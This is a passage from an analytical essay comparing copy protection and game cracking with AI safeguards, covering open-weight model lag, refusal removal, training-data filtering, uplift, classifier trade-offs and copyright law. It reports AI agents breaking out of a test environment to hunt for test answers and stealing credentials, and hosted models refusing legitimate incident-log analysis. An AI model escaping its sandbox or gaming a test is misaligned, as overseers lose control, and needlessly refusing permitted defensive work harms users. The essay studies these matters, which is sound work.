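An anonymous cracker called voices38 has been supplying the safer kind of crack, which removes Denuvo's checks from the game. In September 2026 voices38 released five such cracks in one day, and Denuvo filed a lawsuit over 26 games. The number of games is a poor guide to lost revenue. The list includes *FIFA 20* and *Anno 1800*, which came out in 2019, and by Volckmann's estimates a crack released years after the game costs almost nothing in lost revenue. Cracks of recent games on the list, such as *Resident Evil Requiem*, could have cost much more.

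Tagliaferri's *Causa di Irdeto, DenuvOwO chiude i battenti* reports that another cracking group, DenuvOwO, shut down after the lawsuit. But Van der Sar's *Denuvo Fails to Unmask Game Cracker ‘voices38’, Eyes Private Tracker and Crypto* reports that as of late November, voices38 had just released a crack for *Phantom Blade Zero*, and Denuvo's court-approved requests to Discord, Reddit and Valve had not revealed the cracker's name.

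Each new game gives Irdeto another chance to delay cracks, because the game can ship with a version of Denuvo that nobody has studied yet. If the updates restore even a few weeks of protection per game, publishers may still have reason to pay for them. If day-one bypasses become reliable and easy to use, Denuvo will no longer provide the delay that Volckmann found so valuable.

### Music without locks

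The record companies ran something close to the opposite experiment by removing DRM at different times. EMI removed it from its whole catalogue in 2007, while Sony, Universal and Warner did not finish until 2009. Zhang (2014), in *Intellectual Property Strategy and the Long Tail*, used the gap to estimate how DRM had affected sales. She compared the change in EMI's sales with the change at the labels that still had DRM, using monthly figures for 5,864 albums by 634 artists from 1992 to 2011.

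Zhang found that EMI's digital sales rose by 10 percent after it dropped DRM. Albums that had sold poorly gained 30 percent, while the top sellers gained nothing. The 10 percent figure is less certain, because something else about EMI could have raised its sales in the same years, although Zhang found no sign that its albums were already pulling ahead before the change. The difference between popular and obscure albums is harder to attribute to other changes at EMI, because she measured it within EMI's own catalogue.

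Her explanation is that sharing helps people discover music. She tested this on artists who had released albums with both EMI and another major label, such as Al Green. If people were discovering an artist through unlocked EMI albums, they should also have bought more of that artist's albums from the other label, and they did. As at EMI, the gains went to the less popular albums. Poorly selling albums in jazz and classical music, which people pirated less, also gained more than those in hip-hop and R&B.

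Zhang's results and Volckmann's are compatible. A blockbuster game gets noticed easily, and impatient players have a reason to buy it while its DRM remains uncracked. Most albums struggled to get noticed, and DRM on downloaded songs inconvenienced buyers while hardly delaying pirates, because the same songs were usually on sale on unprotected CDs. Biddle and colleagues had noticed in 2002 that works under DRM were generally also available without it.

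"The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution" argued that stronger protection can drive buyers away, because a song in a DRM wrapper is strictly less useful than the free copy on the darknet. It concluded that sellers would probably earn more from unprotected files and had to compete with the darknet on convenience and low cost. It suggested that this was already happening with films, since few people would bother with a slow illegal download when they could rent the film for a few dollars.

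Legal streaming later put much of this advice into practice. Studies by the European Union Intellectual Property Office found that people in the EU used pirate sites for music, films and television about half as much in 2020 as in 2017, and that music piracy fell most. Piracy rose again in 2021 and 2022, mainly because of television. A single music subscription covers almost everything most listeners want, while a television viewer may need several. This fits the idea that convenience matters but does not prove it, because courts were also ordering internet providers to block pirate sites during those years. The streaming services also kept DRM but made it unobtrusive enough that most subscribers never notice it, so their success supports the advice about convenience better than the advice about unprotected files.

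### How long a hosted model stays ahead

A restriction on a hosted model loses most of its value in the same way as the lock on those songs. Once people can get equally good help from a model without the restriction, one company's refusal no longer keeps the capability from them. The provider's safeguards can delay access until then at most.

Sebastian Raschka calculated the general lag of open-weight models in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), using benchmark scores published by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. On 3 December the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. The research group Epoch AI found a longer lag in cybersecurity in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026). Some of the difference may be due to the reports' dates, because Moonshot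 did not publish the weights of K3.1 Pro until November.

Both lags are near or below the low end of an older estimate. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites a 2024 Epoch AI report that put open-weight models 5 to 22 months behind, depending on the task. The methods differ, so the figures do not show exactly how much the gap has narrowed.

An attacker does not have to wait for an open-weight model if another company's hosted model is poorly guarded. In *Anthropic’s Fable and the State of AI*, Schneier assumed in June 2026 that rival companies' leading models were no more than a few months behind Anthropic's. He put open models less than a year behind.

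Schneier also argued that much of a system's power can come from its harness, the ordinary software that connects a model to tools and divides up its work. A harness is far cheaper to build than a model. After Anthropic announced Mythos in April, a company in Prague reproduced Mythos's few verifiable hacking abilities using a much smaller model and an elaborate harness. Another group reported that several cheaper models working together could match Fable. Benchmark lags may therefore overstate how long skilled attackers have to wait. According to Schneier, Fable's main advance was needing much less expert guidance, so safeguards on such a model probably delay unskilled attackers more than experts.

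In other respects the lag understates the delay, because Raschka measured it from publicly available models and developers keep some of their most capable models back. Selected organisations, for instance, had Mythos about two months before Fable came out. If an open-weight model takes six months to match Fable, defenders with access to Mythos will have had it for about eight.

The delay also starts again with each new model, much as each new game starts a new sales window. If open-weight models stay three months behind, the capabilities of today's best hosted model will be freely available in three months, but by then defenders should have a better one. This helps somewhat in a contest such as computer security, where both sides use AI. It helps less when an attack requires a fixed level of knowledge, because the attacker needs only a model that reaches that level.

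### Using the time

Eventually many developers will be able to reach any given level of capability. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of GPT-3, OpenAI's early large language model. The computing to train it in 2020 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more. Two years later the company Mosaic offered the same performance for about a tenth of that. By 2024, a total of 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computing power than GPT-3 had used. Restrictions on a fixed level of capability would therefore have to cover more developers each year, including smaller ones and perhaps one day individuals.

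Bernardi and colleagues conclude that restrictions need a complement, which they call adaptation. They describe harm from AI as a chain in which a developer creates a capability, the capability spreads, someone uses it dangerously, and that use causes some initial harm, which leads to wider damage. Refusal training and account bans target the early steps, while adaptation targets the later ones, after the capability has spread.

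In their example, a criminal uses AI to write convincing emails to a company's employees and steal confidential information. The company can make its employees' contact details harder to find, which might prevent the attempt. It can train staff to recognise such emails and limit who may open sensitive files, so that fewer attempts succeed. It can also keep false documents on its servers, which would make stolen files less useful. None of these measures depends on whether the criminal's model refuses, so they would keep working even after an unrestricted model catches up.

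Bernardi and colleagues point out that pedestrian deaths in Britain fell partly because of speed limits and safety campaigns. But those changes took decades, and a lag of three to seven months leaves very little time to pass a new law or rebuild a power grid. Software repairs are much easier to make in that time. Schneier reports that organisations with early access to Mythos used it to find and fix many flaws in their own software.

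Suppose a new model can find a certain set of flaws. A tenth of them are in neglected equipment and will never be fixed, but defenders with early access fix half of the remaining fixable flaws every six weeks. If attackers get an equally good model after 12 weeks, about 33 percent of the flaws will still be open. After 24 weeks it will be about 16 percent, and after 48 weeks just over 10 percent. The early months of delay matter most, as they do for game sales. But if defenders do nothing, every flaw will still be there however long the delay lasts.

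This last case is close to Schneier's view of government bans. A week after the order that took Fable offline, he argued that a ban could at best delay the problem briefly. He conceded that the time might be useful if people worldwide used it to agree on a response. But he saw no institution that could impose limits on AI companies everywhere, and no willingness in the United States to regulate them effectively and fairly.

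Schneier's pessimism is more convincing about international rules than about repairs, because a hospital can update its software without waiting for a treaty. His objection also applies much more strongly to a blanket ban than to releasing a model to defenders first. The order led Anthropic to shut off Fable for everyone, so defenders could not use it during the delay either. Mythos's limited release in April had given some defenders a head start.

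### Few attackers, but little room for failure

Millions of people might try to break a lock on films, because almost anyone might like a free film. Very few people want to cause deaths on a large scale, so the number trying to get past an AI restriction meant to prevent this might be in the dozens or hundreds. That number is n in the formula from the first section, 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, and a smaller n makes it much more likely that everyone who tries will fail.

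This advantage is smaller for open-weight models, because someone planning an attack can download a model that a hobbyist altered for role-play. The attacker can use the work of anyone who wants a model without refusals, even if hardly any of them would hurt anyone. On a hosted model, the attacker is more likely to have to find a new jailbreak alone, since the provider can block published ones.

The other difference favours the attacker, because getting past an AI restriction even once could be catastrophic if it gives access to the most dangerous capabilities. No single illegal copy matters to a publisher, which may still make a healthy profit after losing a fifth of its revenue to copying.

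Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 people would use a certain capability to attempt mass harm. With unrestricted access, each has an independent 1 percent chance of succeeding in any year.

| Situation | Chance of at least one success in the first year |
|---|---|
| Everyone has access from the start | 63% |
| Everyone gets access after three months | 53% |
| The same delay, with defences that then cut each person's chance to 0.2% a year | 14% |
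| A restriction stops 90 of the 100 people all year | 10% |

A three-month delay without preparation lowers the risk a little in the first year and doesn't change it in later years. Using those three months to prepare defences lowers the risk much more, and the benefit lasts as long as the defences work.

A game publisher would be delighted with DRM that stopped 90 percent of copying. But if AI misuse would cause an average of one catastrophe a year without restrictions, a restriction that prevented 90 percent of them would still leave roughly a one in ten chance of catastrophe each year. Over ten years, the chance of at least one would reach 63 percent, the same as in a single year with no restriction.

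Most misuse of AI is less extreme. Many people may want help with fraud or with making fake nude pictures of someone they know. The damage to each victim can be severe, but it comes from many separate acts, so preventing half of them prevents a great deal of harm. A provider that deters casual users therefore reduces harm even if determined ones get through. This puts the provider in a position much closer to a publisher's, although it no longer has the advantage of facing only a few attackers.

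In July 2025 Özcan and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, and warned against taking this as evidence of safety. The absence of such misuse is some evidence about the models of that time, because it means that either few people tried to misuse them on that scale or the models did not help them enough. It is much weaker evidence about later models, which could make each attacker more likely to succeed. In the illustration, if a better model raised each person's yearly chance of success from 1 to 3 percent, the restriction that stopped 90 people would leave a yearly risk of 26 percent instead of 10.

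## How a model's abilities differ from a copied film

Every disc of a film has the same contents, so one perfect copy gives away everything the copy protection guarded. A language model has no fixed contents of this kind. It composes a new answer to each question, some of the answers are wrong, and even its developer doesn't have a complete list of what it can do. Removing its refusals may therefore leave it less capable than the original model. The developer can also leave some abilities out before release, whereas a studio has to deliver the whole film because customers won't pay for an incomplete one.

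Software companies can leave content out of a product or include it in locked form, and the games company id Software tried both in the 1990s. In 1993 it gave away the first of the three episodes of *Doom* and sold the other two. Nobody could crack the free version to get the rest of the game, because the rest was not in it. In 1996 the company sold a cheap disc with the free part of *Quake* and encrypted copies of its full games, which customers could unlock by buying a key. Crackers soon wrote a program that produced the keys. Refusal training is like the *Quake* disc, because the ability is still in the model's file and an attacker only has to remove the restraint. Data filtering is meant to work more like the free *Doom*, though a model can sometimes infer what its developer left out.

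### What an altered model loses

Tech Against Terrorism's pilot benchmark, published in July 2026, included two altered models. The organisation sent harmful requests to 27 models, 23 of them open-weight, and graded nearly 2,500 responses. The requests covered 26 types of terrorist misuse, and each came in three versions: one stated a wish to cause harm, one gave no purpose, and one claimed to come from a researcher. The testers asked each question once, without jailbreaks or follow-ups. They counted a response as compliance if it helped with the request, and as hedged compliance if it opened with a refusal and then gave the full answer.

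Overall, the models fully refused in 57 percent of responses. The two altered models, which outsiders made from open-weight originals, complied with 89 and 100 percent of requests.

Those two figures measure how often a model is willing to answer. A model that answered every chemistry question with confident nonsense could also reach 100 percent, and Tech Against Terrorism says that such answers give a terrorist no real help. It also warns, citing other research, that abliteration may damage the largest models, but it doesn't estimate by how much.

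Studies of smaller models suggest that the loss of ability can be slight. Arditi and his colleagues traced refusal to a single pattern of internal activity and reported that suppressing it had little effect on most standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. Scores fell consistently only on a test of whether models repeat popular falsehoods. In 2023 Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish cut the refusal rate of a Llama model with 70 billion weights to about 1 percent for less than $200, and its scores on two general tests held up. The successful attacks by Hossain and colleagues also left most of each model's general knowledge intact.

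The largest model in those three studies had 72 billion weights. Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion, about 39 times as many. Researchers have removed refusals from its predecessor, Kimi K2, which has a trillion weights, so size alone does not prevent the alteration. It is not publicly known whether removing refusals damages the newest models. Tech Against Terrorism has found no major developer that tried to remove the refusals from its own open-weight model before release and published the result, although it thinks a competent team could do so in a few weeks.

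How much a small loss of ability matters depends on the task. Suppose a task has ten steps, any mistake ruins it, and mistakes are independent. A model that gets each step right 99 percent of the time will complete the task about 90 percent of the time (0.99¹⁰). If refusal removal lowers that rate to 95 percent per step, the model will complete the task only about 60 percent of the time. A programmer can run each piece of code, see it fail and ask again, so the errors mostly slow the work. A novice in a laboratory may have no way to tell which step was wrong, whereas anyone can spot a bad copy of a film within seconds.

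Lost performance is therefore an unreliable safeguard. It may work best against unskilled people attempting tasks they can't check, who are among the people developers worry about most. But users can choose among thousands of altered models and avoid the ones that perform poorly.

A model's size can also keep people from running an altered copy at home. Even compressed to half a byte per weight, Kimi K3 would fill 1.4 terabytes, far more than a home computer can run. Tech Against Terrorism calls this a logistical barrier and notes that it would disappear as soon as someone ran an altered version as an online service from a permissive country, since customers would then need only an account.

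### Knowledge that never enters the model

Training a finished model to hide an ability tends to leave the ability in place, as the tests of TAR suggested. In 2023, Jain and colleagues described such training as adding a thin "wrapper" over the ability. Data filtering is meant to prevent the model from learning the ability at all.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough public test. It is the joint study mentioned earlier, which found filtering much more effective than defences added after training. The team trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens (words or fragments of words). It trained some on the whole collection of text and others on a version with material related to biological weapons removed.

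The filter used a list of keywords that a language model compiled from 24,453 documents on sensitive biology. A program passed any training document that contained fewer than two of the listed terms. The strict version of the filter discarded all the others, which came to 8.4 percent of documents in the main phase of training and 9.4 percent in a shorter final phase. A more lenient version used a small classifier in the final phase to keep harmless documents that the keyword search had flagged. Filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing used for training.

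O'Brien and colleagues tested what the models had learned with a multiple-choice exam on knowledge that is harmless in itself but related to biological weapons. A model could score 46 percent by simply picking the longest answer, so the team dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a harder format in which a model had to rate each answer without seeing the alternatives. In that format, the filtered models did no better than chance. They showed no loss on tests of reading comprehension, everyday physical reasoning, or 53 subjects outside the filtered area.

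The team then tried to restore the knowledge by training the filtered models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the kind of text that the filter had removed, but the models still showed substantial resistance. Training on ordinary encyclopedia articles did not restore the knowledge either, though it quickly undid the defences that the team had added to finished models for comparison.

The attack took little compute in absolute terms. It ran for about 17 hours on two Nvidia chips and used roughly one token for every 1,800 in the original training. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands, and that other attacks might work better than theirs. They think the main obstacle would be finding the right text. The documents and exam questions they used, along with similar sets on other subjects, cost their makers more than $200,000, and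 truly dangerous material would be harder to assemble.

To restore an ability that was removed by filtering a model's training data, an attacker must already have much of the missing knowledge. A film pirate doesn't face this obstacle, because decrypting a film doesn't require already having an unencrypted copy. The first premise of the argument against restrictions, that the restricted person holds the restricted thing, is therefore false for filtered models. But the premise about cheap copying still holds. If one well-funded group assembled the missing text and retrained a model, it could publish the result, and later users would need neither the text nor the money.

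### How far filtering can go

The model is small, with 6.9 billion weights, and the team stopped training once the unfiltered version scored above 50 percent on the standard exam, where guessing would score 25 percent. The filter therefore had only a modest amount of knowledge to keep the model from learning. In *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, a talk about the work, Casper called it a proof of concept and said that filtering accurately at large scale is very hard.

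Suppose a collection has 500 million documents, and one in 1,000 is dangerous. A filter that catches 99 percent of the dangerous ones still lets 5,000 through. If it discards 8.4 percent of the collection, as the strict filter did, about 99 of every 100 discarded documents are harmless. A small model might learn little from 5,000 scattered documents, but larger models tend to learn more from each example. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether larger models would need more extensive filtering. They also cite an ineffective attempt to apply filtering to gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI.

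Filtering training data also works better against some harms than others. According to Casper and colleagues, it seems to produce lasting ignorance of a whole field of science but not of a narrow topic. It also does little against general tendencies, such as producing abuse or going along with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this is because a model needs precise facts to explain a laboratory technique but none to be abusive. In two earlier studies, models trained on less toxic text were sometimes easier to jailbreak, perhaps because a model has to recognise harmful behaviour to avoid it. A developer worried about harassment or scam emails would still have to rely on the model's refusals.

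O'Brien and colleagues also had another AI model rewrite the sensitive documents to include errors, then mixed the results into the final phase of training. This brought no clear benefit over filtering alone, and often raised the filtered models' exam scores. The team suspects that even the false documents made the models familiar enough with biology to guess better.

Documents supplied by the user are a more serious weakness. The team wrote 1,000 new questions and gave the models a scientific abstract containing the answer to each. The filtered models did well because filtering had removed facts about biology but not the ability to read. Circuit breaking, a defence that trains a model to scramble its internal processing of dangerous text, prevented this. But none of the defences worked when the team both trained the models further and supplied the abstracts.

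The same weakness could be useful to a company that hosts its model. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the company could filter the model for everyone and then give trusted researchers a database of the missing material. An open-weight developer can't treat trusted researchers differently, so a vaccine researcher who downloads the model gets the same gaps as everyone else and has to fill them in.

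### Kimi K3.1 Pro and hacking

Moonshot AI tried to limit a different ability, hacking, when it announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) connects the decision to growing fears of AI-powered cyberattacks. Moonshot released the model's weights in early November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026).

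*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot noticed the model getting steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws during its later training. Moonshot traced the improvement to security-related text in an intermediate stage of training and to security exercises in the reinforcement learning that followed, where a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. For the public release, Moonshot removed both and kept the general programming material.

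To measure the effect of the removal, Moonshot also trained a version without it. The test used recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. For each flaw, the model received the source code, a short hint and the finished program, and had three attempts to take control of the program. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports the scores from Moonshot's own test.

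| Model | Share of flaws exploited (%) |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the removal | 90.5 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7 |

The removal doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5 to 19 percent, but the released model kept about five-sixths of the improvement over K3. Most of the new skill must have come from material that Moonshot left in, whether general programming practice or security content the company missed.

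This was a weaker form of filtering than the one in *Deep Ignorance*. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a further-trained version of K3, so it started with whatever K3 had already learned about security. A developer that filtered from the beginning might get a larger effect, but it would have to train a model of almost 3 trillion weights again.

K3's results suggest that a model can have strong general ability without being equally good at hacking. In a 32-step simulated attack run by British and American government testers, it reached step 17 on average, while the best American systems reached step 28.5. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* links this weakness to an accusation by Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable. If the accusation is true, it could explain the weakness, because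 distillation can't copy answers that Fable's classifiers blocked. But the weakness did not last. Within about three months, further training had raised K3's score on Moonshot's test from a third to more than four-fifths, even without the removed material.

Moonshot's stated goal was only to keep an open-weight release from pushing hacking ability beyond what was already available. It said K3.1 Pro remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. It also argued that open models help defenders, for instance when they check old code that rarely gets a security review. An 81 percent score is compatible with Moonshot's goal, but it is far from the ignorance that O'Brien and colleagues achieved in biology.

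The DeepSeek score shows how little one developer can do alone. Without the removal, someone looking for the best open-weight model for exploits could have used one that scored 90.5 percent, but they can still use DeepSeek's, which scored 85.7 percent. The removal therefore lowered the best score available to them by at most 4.8 points, about half the drop in the score of Moonshot's own model. Film studios have a milder version of this problem, since a leak from one licensed player exposes every studio's discs. But each studio controls its own titles, and no rival can lawfully release the same film without a lock.

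### Why biology may be easier to leave out

The two experiments are hard to compare directly because one tested small models on exam questions after filtering from the start, while the other tested a huge model on practical tasks after a late removal. Still, there are good reasons to expect filtering to work better in biology than in computer security.

Much of the sensitive knowledge in biology consists of findings about particular organisms that appear in a small share of documents. A model that has never read about an experiment can't easily deduce its result. In programming, the dangerous skill is mostly an ordinary skill put to another use. Someone who repairs a flaw has to understand how the program goes wrong, which is most of what an attacker needs. Casper and colleagues treat the overlap between attack and defence in computer security as an open problem for filtering.

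A model can also learn to hack software through practice. An exploit either works or fails, often within seconds, so reinforcement learning can teach the skill without any documents about hacking. An experiment on a biological virus, by contrast, takes a laboratory and weeks of work.

Biology's advantage may shrink as models get better at reasoning. Tech Against Terrorism argues that a system trained to reason like a chemist with a doctorate will understand explosives, because the competence that makes it useful also makes it dangerous. Casper and colleagues cite research in which language models inferred facts that their training text only implied, and ask whether dangerous abilities could emerge from data that a filter had approved. Nobody has a theory that can predict this. The results from models with 6.9 billion weights show that filtering can work for a model that mostly recalls facts,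 but they are much weaker evidence about one that can derive them.

### What an answer adds

A person who can hand a model the right scientific paper could also read it. O'Brien and colleagues make this point about their own test with abstracts, and they wrote its questions to be trivial for a non-expert who has the abstract. The filtered models' good scores therefore show that filtering does not stop a model from using documents, but not that the model gave anyone much help.

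The danger of a model's answer depends on how much it helps someone do beyond what they could have done without it, which researchers call uplift. Films have no real equivalent. Someone can't assemble an unreleased film from public sources, so an unlocked copy gives them the whole work when they had none of it. Other copies do matter, as with songs that were already on unprotected CDs, but only if they contain the same recording. Someone without the model's answer may still get parts of it from search engines, textbooks, other people or other models.

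Tech Against Terrorism tried to measure this. For a given request, an automated system gathered from the web what a competent person could have found in a similar time. The testers then graded how much further the model's answer went. On chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, 15 of the 27 models gave at least one answer that went beyond public information, and nine of them gave technically accurate instructions that someone could act on.

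A single answer was enough to put a model among the 15, so that figure is weak evidence of how often it happens. The measurement also depends on the quality of the search, because a weak search makes every model look more dangerous. A patient person with access to a university library might find things that an automated search missed. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the claim that models only repeat what is easy to find online.

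Tech Against Terrorism also objects to looking for one decisive secret. A long conversation can correct a misunderstanding, suggest a next step and make an isolated person feel that someone takes the plan seriously, and small amounts of help add up. The organisation has recorded more than 30 real plots or attacks in which AI assisted with the operation, linked to more than 70 deaths. The tally shows that attackers use these systems, but not how many attacks would have failed without them.

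Developers have had the same difficulty. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices seeking biological weapons. A film studio, by contrast, knows that an unlocked copy of its film is useful to the person who has it.

Uplift also complicates the case for filtering. Much of a model's training text comes from the public web, so a determined person could find many of the facts that a filter removes. The uplift often comes from the model selecting the relevant facts, explaining them and applying them to a particular problem. A filtered model that can search the web may recover some of this ability along with the facts. But a model that was not trained on virology might read an abstract correctly and still miss a mistake in someone's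 procedure. O'Brien and colleagues tested answers to single questions, not that kind of extended help, so nobody yet knows how much of an expert's judgement a filtered model can regain from documents.

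## The cost to legitimate users and the reach of the law

Safeguards such as data filtering limit honest researchers as well as attackers. Critics of DRM have long complained more broadly that restrictions burden honest users but barely slow people determined to get around them. Defenders usually answer that locks keep honest people honest. Felten, the computer scientist who warned of "break once, infringe anywhere", replied in 2003 that "Keeping honest users honest is like keeping tall users tall". Doctorow quotes this line in *The battle for Ring Zero* to argue against people who want computers to control their owners.

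Felten's line leaves out people who will pay for a game only while copying it is inconvenient. There must be many of them if a crack in the first week costs a game a fifth of its revenue, as Volckmann estimated. But the history of music DRM strongly supports the first half of the complaint, about honest users.

### A paper withdrawn and a CD recalled

In September 2000, the Secure Digital Music Initiative, a group of record and electronics companies, invited the public to attack its technologies for protecting music. Four of these technologies were watermarks, signals hidden in a recording that a player can detect but a listener should not hear. For each watermark, contestants received one song with and without the mark, and a second song only with it. They had about three weeks to remove the mark from the second song without spoiling the sound.

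Felten's team, from Princeton, Rice University and Xerox, reported that it had defeated all four. The team turned down the prize money, which came with a confidentiality agreement, and wrote a paper. In April 2001, shortly before the team was due to present it, an executive of the Recording Industry Association of America wrote to Felten, warning that publishing the paper could lead to legal action under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA). The team withdrew the paper. The association then said it had never intended to sue, and Felten presented the work at another conference that August. A federal court dismissed his request for a ruling that he had the right to publish.

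The letter delayed the paper by about four months. It worked on Felten because he was publicly identifiable, with an employer and a place on a conference programme. It would have had no effect on an anonymous contestant who had found the same weaknesses and kept quiet.

Four years later, Sony BMG sold music CDs that installed copy-protection software on customers' Windows computers. One of the programs, XCP, hid itself by making Windows conceal every file whose name began with a certain string of characters, so any other program could hide its files by using the same string. The Windows specialist Mark Russinovich exposed this on 31 October 2005. Within two weeks, criminals were circulating malware that used XCP to hide. An early removal tool left behind a component that let any website run programs on the computer.

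Sony BMG recalled the discs, which covered about 50 albums. Under a later settlement with the Federal Trade Commission, customers could claim up to $150 for damage they caused while trying to remove the software. Someone who downloaded the same album illegally got neither the copy protection nor the security hole, so in this case the restriction harmed only the people who had paid.

J. Alex Halderman, a student of Felten's, had found problems with the software weeks before Russinovich published, but he delayed publishing while he consulted lawyers about the DMCA. Customers' computers stayed exposed in the meantime.

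### Attack logs that a model would not read

An AI safeguard hindered a defender in July 2026. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an intrusion by an autonomous AI agent, which entered through a malicious dataset, stole credentials and spread through several of the company's internal computer clusters over a weekend. The staff wanted AI models to read a log of more than 17,000 events to work out what the agent had done.

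They first tried leading hosted models. The log was full of real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not tell an investigator from an attacker. According to Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, the models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work". Fable had returned to service with its stricter new classifier only eight days before the attack began. It is unclear how much of the blocking the classifier caused.

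The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on their own machines. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and the stolen credentials in the log never left the company. Hugging Face advised other defenders to have a capable model ready on their own hardware before they need it. A small firm or a hospital may have neither the hardware nor the staff to follow that advice.

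The AI researcher Andrew Ng saw the episode as a clear example of open models making defence easier. In *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, Ng (2026) complained that guardrails had stopped closed models from helping, after another closed model had launched the attack. The complaint is fair with respect to honest users. But the incident is poor evidence that safeguards barely slow determined attackers, because this attacker did not have to get past any.

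OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that the agent consisted of its own models, which it had been testing for hacking ability. To measure their full ability, the company had reduced their refusals and left off the classifiers it uses in public products. The models broke out of the test environment and searched Hugging Face's database for the test's answers. The incident does not show how long the usual safeguards would have delayed a criminal trying the same thing. Hugging Face wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

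### What a wide margin buys

Anthropic openly accepts that its classifiers block honest people. It calls the probably harmless requests they block a safety margin, and for Fable it made this margin much wider than in any earlier release. It expected the change to frustrate users, but considered that an acceptable tradeoff for making the model's other abilities widely available. The margin also makes some jailbreaks less harmful, since a trick that gets only slightly past the classifier usually reaches requests that were harmless anyway.

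How worthwhile this trade-off is depends on the numbers. Suppose a model receives a million requests about computer security, and 1,000 of them come from attackers. The rates below are invented.

| | Narrow margin | Wide margin |
|---|---|---|
| Share of honest requests blocked | 1% | 10% |
| Honest requests blocked | 9,990 | 99,900 |
| Share of attackers' requests blocked | 90% | 99% |
| Attackers' requests answered | 100 | 10 |

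The wide margin stops 90 more of the attackers' requests but also blocks about 90,000 more legitimate ones, or roughly 1,000 for each attacker's request stopped. That may be well worth it if one answer could help shut down a hospital and a blocked programmer loses five minutes. It is worth less if attackers can get equally good answers elsewhere. If an unrestricted model provides them for half of those 90 requests, the margin blocks about 2,000 legitimate requests for each attack it prevents.

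Anthropic's defence is therefore strongest for abilities that only its model has. Reading attack logs was not one of them, since GLM-5.2 did it the same week. David Sacks had defended the government's alarm over Fable in June, but Ng quotes him as saying that there is no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without issue. That makes sense for log analysis, but as a general rule it would let the least careful developer set the standard for everyone.

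Developers can also reduce the burden on legitimate users over time. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes a later update that made the classifier block many fewer harmless questions about biology. For security work, OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its trusted access programme after the attack. Vetting users addresses the cause of the problem, because an investigator and an intruder can submit the same log, and a developer can tell them apart only by knowing who they are. But defenders have to apply in advance, and those who have never heard of the programme will probably discover it during an emergency.

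### What section 1201 bans

American copyright law accommodates honest users of DRM in another way, through a broad ban with exceptions. The ban is in section 1201 of the DMCA, passed in 1998. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Exemptions to Prohibition Against Circumvention of Technological Measures* (2024), it is generally unlawful to circumvent technology that prevents unauthorised access to copyrighted works, including films, books, games and software. The section also bans supplying tools to do this, which was the basis of the studios' case against 2600.com. A parallel ban covers supplying tools that defeat limits on copying.

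A person can break the first rule without infringing anyone's copyright, for instance by decrypting a DVD they own in order to study it. Congress wrote some exceptions into the statute, including narrow ones for encryption research and security testing. The Librarian of Congress can add temporary exemptions every three years, on the recommendation of the head of the Copyright Office. A temporary exemption lets someone break a lock but does not let anyone sell them the means to do so.

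The conditions can be demanding. University researchers may decrypt films to analyse them by computer, but only if the university lawfully owns a copy of each film and secures the collection as it would its own highly confidential information. The university must also answer copyright owners' reasonable questions about that security. Opponents of the exemption had been sending researchers letters asking such questions, and the U.S. Copyright Office shared another federal agency's concern about the letters.

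The 2024 review also considered AI. Jonathan Weiss had petitioned for an exemption to study bias in generative models, and his supporters wanted it to cover research on harmful output in general. They said they feared losing their accounts with no way to appeal, and bans that extended to their email addresses and credit cards. The Justice Department's computer-crime section wrote to stress the value of such research. NTIA, a Commerce Department agency that the Copyright Office must consult, supported enabling the research.

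The U.S. Copyright Office recommended against the exemption for two reasons. An exemption would not solve the researchers' problem, since a company could still close their accounts for breaking its terms of service, and their methods did not appear to count as circumvention under section 1201 anyway. The Office suggested that Congress might wish to act instead.

The decision concerned hosted systems, because the researchers had shown no case in which section 1201 hindered work on open-weight models. According to one study they cited, independent testing had concentrated on Meta's models because people could attack them on their own machines without losing an account. Restrictions on hosted models had thus led independent testers to use open-weight models two years before Hugging Face's staff did the same.

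The Librarian adopted the recommendation in full, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding* (2024). The Center for Cybersecurity Policy welcomed the outcome in part in *A partial win for AI red teaming from the Copyright Office*, but noted that existing legal protections for testers generally cover security flaws, not problems such as bias.

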